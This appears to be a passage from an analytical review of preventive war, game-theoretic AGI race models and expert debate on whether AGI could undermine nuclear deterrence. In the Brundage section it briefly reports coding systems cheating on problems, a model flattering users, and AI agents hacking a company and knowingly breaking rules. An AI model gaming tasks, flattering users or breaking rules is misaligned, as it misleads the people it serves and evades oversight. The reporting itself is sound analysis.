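Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that can invest in nuclear weapons while a second state observes its progress imperfectly. Chance affects both when the programme advances and when the second state finds out. If the two cannot make a deal, the second state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting avoids a war over a programme that is still far from producing a weapon, but the programme may succeed before the second state notices, or the second state may attack a programme that had made less progress than it thought. Bas and Coe report that the actual progress of nuclear programmes, together with intelligence estimates of it, explains how most such confrontations turned out.

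Bas and Coe's model suggests that not knowing when a rival will finish its weapon leads a state first to hold back and then, perhaps abruptly, to attack. They prove in the appendix that no war occurs once the rival has the weapon, because the other state settles on terms that reflect the new balance of power. AGI might follow the same pattern if it gave its owner a moderate advantage, but an owner with a decisive advantage might have no need to settle.

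A state watching a rival would also find it harder to tell when AGI was imminent than when a nuclear bomb was. Inspectors of a nuclear programme can measure its stock of enriched uranium and know roughly how much a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, or whether more computing power would be enough.

Bas and Coe find that delaying nuclear programmes or monitoring them better may encourage states to start them. Perhaps a state that can monitor a rival closely feels able to wait longer before attacking, which lets the rival's programme get further. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* warns that sabotage and the ability to launch preventive attacks may also have this effect, and reports that a measure which discourages one state may encourage another. A government planning to sabotage a foreign AI project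 might therefore need to consider how other countries with AI projects would respond.

In separate work on agreements to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The state trying to stop the programme enforces an early deal with sanctions and a late one with the threat of immediate attack, but it must offer more to get the late deal. A state that expects this larger offer will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. Two governments negotiating over AGI might disagree about whether a programme was at an early or late stage.

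### An illustration: attack now or wait a year

An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of waiting. A leader fears that a rival's AGI will give the rival an advantage that would do 100 units of harm. Attacking the project would itself bring 20 units of harm and have a 50% chance of preventing the advantage.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival gains the advantage if nobody interferes, and suppose this would do 100 units of harm. Without an attack, the expected harm is 100*p*. An attack does 20 units of harm itself and leaves half of the danger, so the expected harm is 20 + 50*p*. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.4. If the rival's advantage would do 400 units of harm, the comparison is between 400*p* and 20 + 200*p*, and the threshold falls to 0.1.

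An attack is worthwhile only if the probability of the harm it might prevent is above a threshold. That threshold is the attacker's expected losses from the attack divided by the product of the attack's success rate and the size of the harm. If the losses were 60, the success rate 50 percent and the harm 100, the threshold would be 1.2, so no probability would be high enough to justify an attack. The prospect of nuclear retaliation could easily raise the expected losses that far, which is one reason nuclear deterrence is central to Fearon's 2025 essay on AGI.

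A leader may have only a vague idea of *p*, but the more harm the leader imagines, the less evidence an attack seems to need. With three faces of Lohn's die hidden, the chance of a star was somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. That range includes 0.4, the threshold for a leader who fears a harm of 100, so it doesn't settle whether that leader should attack. The whole range is above 0.1, the threshold for a leader who fears a harm of 400, so that leader has a case for attacking.

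So far the leader has had to choose between attacking and never attacking. Now suppose that *p* is 0.5 and the leader will learn the truth in a year. If the leader waits, there is an even chance that the project proves harmless and no attack is needed. If it proves dangerous, the leader can still attack, though the rival may have had time to protect it. The average losses are as follows.

| Choice | Harm of 100 | Harm of 400 |
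|---|---|---|
| Attack now (works 50% of the time) | 45 | 120 |
| Wait; a later attack works 40% of the time | 40 | 130 |
| Wait; a later attack works 20% of the time | 50 | 170 |
| Never attack | 50 | 200 |

Waiting spares the leader a 50 percent chance of losing 20 on a needless attack, which reduces the average loss by 10. But a later attack is less likely to work. With a harm of 100, a fall in the success rate from 50 to 40 percent adds 5 to the average loss, so waiting is better. A fall to 20 percent adds 15, so attacking now is better. The two choices are equal at 30 percent. With a harm of 400, the benefit of waiting is still only 10, but even a fall to 40 percent adds 20 to the average loss, so attacking now is better.

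All of this assumes that the leader will learn the truth. If the year brought no new information and a later attack worked 40 percent of the time, the loss from waiting would be 50, compared with 45 from attacking now. If intelligence identified both dangerous and harmless projects correctly 80 percent of the time, the loss from waiting would be 44, barely less than from attacking now. Below 75 percent accuracy, attacking now would bring the smaller loss. METR's estimates for a single model were far apart, so a year of watching a foreign AI project might well not provide 75 percent accuracy.

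Uncertainty favours waiting when good evidence is on its way, a later attack would work nearly as well, and a needless attack would have serious consequences. These conditions would usually hold if AGI were thought to be decades away. It favours striking when the evidence is unlikely to improve and the chance to attack will soon be gone, especially if the leader fears an enormous loss. An intelligence explosion could create such a situation within weeks. So could a rival that began moving its data centres underground, even if only to protect them, because a watching government would see that an attack on them would soon fail.

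### Objections to the models

Leaders do not use tables like this one to make decisions. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty about an opponent's military characteristics promotes peace only when the information justifies it, and that leaders and their advisers often think their information is more precise than it is. It finds this error most common when a leader has no combat experience or when the officials who conduct diplomacy are left out of the estimates. In the illustration with a harm of 100, a leader who mistook a probability of 0.5 for 0.9 would expect a loss of 65 from attacking now and 72 from waiting, even if a later attack would work 40 percent of the time, and so would attack when waiting was the better choice. Too much confidence that the probability was low would prevent an attack.

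Another difficulty is that people with the same information can sincerely disagree. Fearon assumes that rational people with the same information must reach the same conclusion. When military analysts interpret the same facts differently because the world is complicated, he treats this as a limit on their rationality and leaves it out of his main theory. Such disagreement is hard to leave out of a theory about AGI, because experts who have seen the same test results disagree about whether AI is a mirage, a normal technology or a future power in its own right. Two governments could open every laboratory to each other and still disagree about this, so measures against secrecy would not be enough.

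Sincere disagreement about AGI need not lead to war, however. A government that thinks AGI is mostly hype should be willing to give up its programme in return for small concessions, and a rival that fears AGI should be glad to make them. The danger arises when a government expects its own AGI to bring great and harmless benefits, while its rival expects to be at that government's mercy. The government will then see little reason to offer concessions and may mistake the rival's threats for simple aggression.

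*War Is in the Error Term* criticizes Fearon's theory more generally, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If this is right, the theories can show which situations around AGI are more dangerous, but they cannot predict which will end in an attack.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the usual account of the commitment problem does not explain how fighting solves it. This matters for AGI because a rival could rebuild after an attack. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but the engineers may survive and copies of the software may exist elsewhere. The illustration treated a successful attack as permanent. According to Powell, a state may also go to war because eliminating a threat is cheaper than guarding against it forever. That reasoning fails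 if an attack only delays an AGI programme, because the attacker would have to fight the war and still guard against the next attempt.

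## Mathematical models of an AGI race

A state that cannot permanently stop a rival's AGI programme may try to outrun it. Several researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Most of their models concern how much safety a state would give up for speed, and leave out the option of attacking. The models' results also conflict on whether a state that learned more about its rival would slow down or speed up.

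### When a state would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice by each of two countries. Each picks either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety, without knowing what the other has picked. Exactly one country reaches AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, they have equal chances of reaching AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both incur a loss *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

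Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

In words, the extra chance of winning, multiplied by what winning adds, exceeds the shared cost. Each country then does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but accelerates if the other accelerates, because the danger then exists anyway and holding back would only lower its chance of winning.

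Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 before the shared cost, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for it, 26 for its rival | 54 for it, 6 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, a country whose rival holds back gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by holding back too, so it accelerates. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 50. With a cost of 30, accelerating alone brings only 54. Mutual restraint is then stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone. Believing that the first mover has a smaller advantage can have the same effect. If the cost stays at 10 but the runner-up would get 70 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone is 9 before subtracting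 the cost, so restraint is stable again. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any lead in AI would last, which is a reason to think *B*, the runner-up's payoff, might be high.

Even when restraint is stable, a country needs some trust in its rival to choose restraint. In the original example, accelerating always brings a gain of 24, but it adds the shared loss, *c*, only if the rival is holding back. So a country should hold back only if *c* multiplied by the chance that its rival is holding back exceeds 24. It must be more than 80 percent confident of its rival's restraint if *c* is 30, but only more than 10 percent confident if *c* is 240.

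Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the payoffs in the same way, and they list this among the model's limitations. The assumption matters a lot because a race can start if just one government takes the danger lightly. Suppose one government puts the cost at 30 and the other puts it at 10. The second will accelerate regardless. If the first knows this, it will accelerate too, since holding back would leave it with 6 instead of 30.

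The date of AGI matters in a second version of the model, in which the countries play round after round. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and in the meantime both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If each keeps to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *r*₁ − *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and *r*₂ is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With a shared cost of 10, the second bracket is 24 − 10 = 14. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint must earn over 14 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 5 percent, an advantage of 0.74 is about enough.

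Restraint is thus much easier when AGI is distant, provided that countries benefit from restraint in the meantime. They may not, since a company with a better model can usually sell more of it in the short term. Each country would then have to threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat works if cheating can be detected and mutual restraint has a higher payoff per round than mutual acceleration. The model also assumes that *p* is constant. If AGI became more likely with each round, restraint that was stable at first could break down later.

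### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared loss makes restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race has begun.

Tan starts from a puzzle in investment theory. A firm considering an irreversible investment of uncertain value often does best to wait until it knows more, and the value of waiting rises with the uncertainty. Fear of losing to a rival encourages firms to invest sooner, but Weeds (2002), whom Tan cites, found that rivals in a patent race may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough. AGI is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China appear to be speeding up.

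Tan's explanation is that waiting protects a firm from its own mistakes but would not protect a state from its rival's. In the model, two states compete and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI, at a cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AGI is worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. An unsafe one costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are

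leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. As long as the follower's share is below half, leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π),

and *D* does not appear. For deployment to be better than getting nothing at all, *V* must exceed a threshold that does include *D*:

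*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

When *V* lies between the first and second thresholds, a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe would cost each state 500. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 137.5. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each state tries to lead. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the second threshold to 262.5 but does not change the first.

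The follower's loss of 100 assumes that the rival deploys AGI immediately. If both states waited, each would get zero, which is better than losing 30. Because the race is under way, Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, whereas Abraham and colleagues allow each side's restraint to depend on the other's. This difference explains most of their disagreement about catastrophe. In nuclear deterrence, which Tan uses as a comparison, a state that waits survives, and the threshold for attacking first rises with the losses from war. With the numbers above, that threshold would be 137.5, the same as for an AGI that was worth deploying in itself.

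A state could also benefit from waiting when its rival is certain to deploy eventually. Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, so the follower gains nothing from any safety research the rival does before deploying. If a delay raised the chance of a safe AGI from 80 to 95 percent, the follower's expected loss would fall from 100 to 25. That is less than the 30 the state would lose by leading now, even though the rival would take the whole prize. Tan leaves the full value of waiting to future work, and the two thresholds do not depend on how uncertain *V* is. The model therefore gives a reason a shared catastrophe might not deter states, but it only partly solves the puzzle about uncertainty.

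The cancellation also requires both states to be equally careful. A state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' chances of being safe. If a state thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent, the premium is 50, enough to make it deploy an AGI with no economic value. In that case, an accident that made catastrophe look worse would speed up the race. Conversely, if the state thought its rival's AGI was 90 percent likely to be safe, it would try to lead only if AGI was worth more than 75, instead of 12.5.

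### Knowing who is ahead

The models so far assume that each state knows how capable its rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also considers the case where it does not. In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

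Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose

*s* = µ / (*en*),

or full safety if µ is at least *en*. For two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5. At that level, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of all cases that it would have won anyway, and so lose 0.005. The gain and the loss balance, and neither team wants to move.

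If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second. In both cases, *s* cannot exceed 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Situation | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
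|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, strong enmity (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, weaker enmity (µ = 0.25, *e* = 0.5) | 75% | 89% | 83% |

In the first row, ignorant teams take no risks because, on average, cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. If capabilities are public, a leader that sees its rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. With these numbers, the gap is small enough for this to happen in three-quarters of races.

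More knowledge sometimes reduces the risk. In the second row, teams that know everyone's capability cause fewer disasters than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies today test their models constantly and know much more about their own position, so the comparison between the second and third columns is probably more relevant to them. Which of the two is safer depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

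The model also contradicts Tan about catastrophe. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a team considers a rival's success relative to a disaster, so *e* would fall if the team came to see disaster as much worse. For two ignorant teams with µ equal to 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar ideas to a moratorium on ASI. A Frontrunner and a Laggard each choose to pause or to race. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*, where *C* may be greater than 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

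*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is "technological uncertainty". Racing against a state that has paused has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's relative capability. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *Q* − 1,

where *Q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. In words, the cost of catastrophe must outweigh the extra chance of victory that racing would bring, and the temptation to race is greatest for a state that expects to lose. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

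These thresholds determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. Suppose that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to, which they call Trust. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do, which they call Safe Harmony. The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. If the Frontrunner leads by 0.2, the Laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it alone races. If the harm from catastrophe is 3 times the value of a safe victory, the Laggard races, while the Frontrunner, which is likely to win anyway, pauses.

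Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a cost of 3 produces Safe Harmony instead of Trust. Roussel and colleagues conclude that doubt about whether ASI is possible encourages restraint. Their model does not quite support this, because one of the two states always develops ASI. A larger σ only makes the winner more random, so racing has less effect on who wins. The result is still useful, but it concerns states that doubt whether effort decides the race. In the model, a mutual pause also ends with one state safely reaching ASI, so pausing is more attractive than a lasting ban would be.

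Roussel and colleagues conjecture that states would find a moratorium easier to keep if they did not know which of them was ahead. Their formulas support this in at least one case. Suppose, in the earlier example of Subversion, that each state thinks it equally likely to be 0.2 ahead or 0.2 behind. Racing against a paused rival would then raise its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent, a much smaller proportional gain than the Laggard's when it knows it is behind. Each state therefore does better to pause, whatever the other does. If they learned which was ahead, the Laggard would start to race.

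### Does better information calm the race?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. Learning how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, by showing a leader that its rival is close behind or a laggard that it must gamble. Learning that a rival is holding back can make the race less dangerous. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that faced a shared cost of 30 and thought its rival equally likely to hold back or accelerate would accelerate. If an inspection made it 90 percent confident that the rival was holding back, it would hold back too. If the shared cost were only 10, the same inspection would not change its decision, because accelerating would be the better choice in any case.

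Tan considers a third kind, information about how soon the rival could deploy. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is years away, the leading state can stop worrying about pre-emption and spend more time on safety. If it shows that the rival is about to deploy, a state that is behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. This is plausible, but Tan argues for it only in words, because the model has no variable for what each state knows about the other.

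Inspectors could not easily provide one kind of information without the others. An inspector who counts a rival's chips to check that it is keeping to a pause also learns how quickly the rival could restart, which might alarm a state that was otherwise willing to wait.

The effect of information also depends on whether a model's competitors choose once or repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, so information can give them a reason to cut corners but cannot help them punish a rival for doing so. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint may depend on such punishment, which a country could not carry out without seeing its rival cheat. Information is therefore more likely to help if AGI arrives after years of observable progress than if a single decision settles the race.

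These effects matter much less if there is no single big winner. In the models by Armstrong, Abraham, Tan, Roussel and their colleagues, nobody would race if the runner-up did as well as the winner, and learning about the rival would not change that. The results also depend on the assumption that catastrophe is shared. If an unsafe AGI harmed only the state that deployed it, the loss would no longer cancel out in Tan's comparison. With the earlier numbers, the threshold at which a state tries to lead would rise from 12.5 to 137.5. A state would also have less reason to want to know about a rival's carelessness, because it would harm only the rival.

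### Assumed payoffs and the option of attack

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers, including the AI Impacts survey, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such disasters at least a 10 percent chance. If the figure were 5 percent, evenly matched states would need to put the cost of catastrophe at about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a mutual pause became stable. (In this model a smaller risk also brings a smaller gain in speed.)

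The paper also argues that states have grown more afraid of catastrophe since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and international summits. These are evidence of growing concern, but not of how a head of government would weigh catastrophe against defeat by a rival. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

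The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the companies that build AI. A president who wants to hold back may not be able to make a company do so, and a company may run risks its government knows nothing about. Roussel and colleagues add that an election every four years can pull a government away from its country's long-term interest.

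A model in which states race recklessly is not evidence that they would fight. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closest to addressing war, using a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the payoffs include the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues also find that fear of a shared disaster can make cooperation possible, but in their model, unlike in Root's,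 repetition can help to sustain restraint.

Adding the option of an attack to the example based on Tan's model gives some idea of which states might choose it. In that example, a state expected to lose 30 by deploying AGI first and 100 if its rival did. Suppose it could also destroy the rival's project for certain, but would lose 60 by doing so. A state able to deploy its own AGI would still prefer to race. A state too far behind to deploy anything would prefer to attack, and the more it feared an unsafe AGI, the greater the loss it would accept to stop its rival.

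## Expert arguments about which unknown is dangerous

A government cannot use the race models to estimate how much AGI would be worth or how much harm it could do, so it has to turn to experts, who disagree. Much of their argument appears in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, whose editors asked how a race to AGI would affect international security. Some of the disagreement arises because the contributors define AGI differently, but most of it is substantive.

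### A long wait or a fast race

Kreps thinks the danger lies in the "pre-AGI zone", her term for the years in which states expect AGI but cannot tell how close anyone is to it. This doubt worsens the security dilemma and may tempt a state to strike before its rival grows stronger. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI adds another problem because private companies do most of the leading work, on schedules no government sets. A company's blunder could therefore set off an escalation that neither state intended.

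On this view, the arrival of AGI would reduce the danger. Kreps sees AGI less as a weapon than as a forecasting tool. A government could use it to estimate how sanctions would hurt its own economy, how a blockade would affect domestic politics, or whether a proxy war was likely to spread. Rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. In her account, governments and companies would build their own systems rather than share one under the United Nations, and would agree on common ways to test them and present the results. She argues that AI's tendency to produce sameness, which critics complain about in writing and art, would be useful in a crisis.

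Her case for moving faster assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off, which leaves a long ambiguous period to shorten. It also assumes moderate transparency, in which rivals can see signs of progress such as test results and the scale of training, but not the code or the data. She admits that openness can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. She responds that states can open up in small steps, because even bitter rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

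Kreps also warns that secretive projects might produce a patchwork of "almost-AGIs" with unpredictable faults, and that leaders might trust an AI's mistaken forecast. She recommends tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use to counter secrecy, and she welcomes the Trump administration's support for openly released models. She wants armed forces to test the systems early and write procedures for known faults to guard against bad forecasts. Those procedures would do little about a mistake shared by several systems. If American and Chinese systems shared a false assumption about how wars escalate, their agreement would make both governments more confident in it.

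The nuclear comparison also supports her argument less than it first appears. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the atomic bomb was invented. If AGI followed the same pattern, the most dangerous years would begin when it arrived. People also disagree so much about what counts as AGI that it is unclear how anyone would know the pre-AGI zone had ended.

Even if AGI did end the ambiguity, shortening the wait would help only if it did not make each year much more dangerous. If, for illustration, the chance of war were 1 percent per year, a 20-year wait would carry an 18 percent chance of war. Cutting the wait to 5 years would reduce this to 5 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if the rush raised the yearly risk to 4 percent, the 5-year wait would also carry about an 18 percent chance of war.

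Brundage thinks a rush would greatly raise the risk because competitors cut corners. A couple of years before he wrote, AI companies sometimes held back finished models for many months. By 2025, their published reports described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. He allows that better procedures explain some of this change, but they should also have caught more of the known faults, and companies were still releasing models with obvious ones. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely available coding systems cheated on the problems people gave them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy under which it might relax its safeguards if others did. RAND researchers judged that leading companies were years away from being able to stop a capable state's hackers.

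Of the four crises Brundage expects, two could start a war between states. In a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated weapons react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before leaders understand what is happening. He calls the other pre-emptive war, though it is closer to preventive war. A state strikes because it believes its rival will soon be able to disable its nuclear forces or break into its networks at will. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop deterrence, install hotlines and build contacts between their armed forces. With AI, he thinks, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as it already does among companies. The remaining two crises are a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack that AI makes possible, and the loss of control over an advanced AI.

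This urgency comes partly from the dates he gives. He predicted that computers will outdo people at almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027, which is still more than a year away. But he also made several predictions for the end of 2025, which can already be checked.

Brundage thought AI would probably be superhuman by then in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics. For coding, at least, this was too early. In April 2026, METR's longest time horizon at 80 percent success was only 1.5 hours, while programmers often work on a project for weeks. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, was still forecasting its Automated Coder as a future event. Brundage's prediction that systems would be more autonomous and have more visible economic effects was more accurate. Rendall and colleagues report that coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering.

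He also expected a transformation of cybersecurity by the end of 2025. One striking sign of it came some months late, in August 2026, when METR and OpenAI published investigations of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite these investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. His prediction that biological attacks would become dramatically easier is the hardest to check, because the number of attacks is a poor measure of how hard they are to carry out. Overall, Brundage seems to have been right about the direction of change but too early on at least one important date, which is a reason to expect the end of 2027 to be too early as well.

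Kreps and Brundage both want rivals to be able to see each other's progress, but they disagree about speed and about whether a fast race would allow this visibility. Kreps relies on signs such as computing power and energy use, which show how large a project is. Brundage doubts that these signs can show whether the computers are doing civilian or military work. He adds that a country may run its projects in data centres abroad, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing also encourages secrecy. A race that is both fast and visible therefore looks unlikely, which undermines the case for speed but not for openness.

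### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that much of the alarm about a rival's progress toward AGI assumes a military advantage that AGI could not provide. He points out that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. With nuclear weapons, North Korea can deter an invasion alone, and a country that AGI had made enormously rich still could not conquer it safely.

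Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more, as Kim Jong Un presumably does about staying in power.

To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. One can always imagine an AI that could do so, but Fearon likens such imagining to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If planners assume that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, they will find no defence worth building, and the only rational policy will be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence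 could not do.

The laws of physics are the firmest limit on what intelligence can achieve, but they rule out little beyond things like travelling faster than light. Randomness rules out more. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no intelligence can predict the choice, because it lacks the information it would need. Complexity also limits prediction. Whether a war between the United States and China would turn nuclear depends on a vast number of interactions that nobody can observe, so more intelligence would not produce a reliable answer. A brilliant design for a swarm of drones would not be enough to win a war either, because people would still have to build factories, train units and make thousands of small decisions, often while wanting different things.

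An attempt to disarm a nuclear power would face several of these limits at once. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. If this took 1,000 steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, and failures were independent, the chance that every step worked would be only 37 percent. At 99.99 percent reliability it would be 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of some failure and perhaps the loss of a city. In practice the attacker would not know these figures, because it could not rehearse the attack. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon doubts anyone could tell whether they were better or just more misleading.

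He draws support from *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist about AI and nuclear war. To find hidden launchers, an attacker must combine reports from many kinds of sensor into one picture. According to Fearon, Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum computer, could solve this problem well enough for a disarming strike. Such results usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, so a real attacker might face an easier one. The defender can make it harder, though, by adding decoys.

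Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. The other side could use missiles that change course at random, or deliver its warheads without missiles. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines visible in the open ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. Some of these measures would preserve deterrence but create new dangers. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could be stolen or go off by accident, and their discovery could start a war.

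Fearon applies this reasoning to five national security problems that Mitre and Predd expect from AGI: a sudden first-mover advantage from "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own and threaten security, and strategic instability. He considers the wonder weapons and the shift in power too unlikely to justify a costly arms race or an attack. He worries most about non-experts, writing that if anyone could make a deadly, infectious germ, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He also fears that propaganda produced with AGI could destroy the trust that governments need to act. He takes no position on AI systems that act on their own, and his reassurance does not cover that danger.

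Others think that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that those with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have far better drones, or a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid and other infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent even that retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping every missile. Hendrycks and colleagues add that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, so the decisive weapon might be one that nobody has thought of. They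 compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

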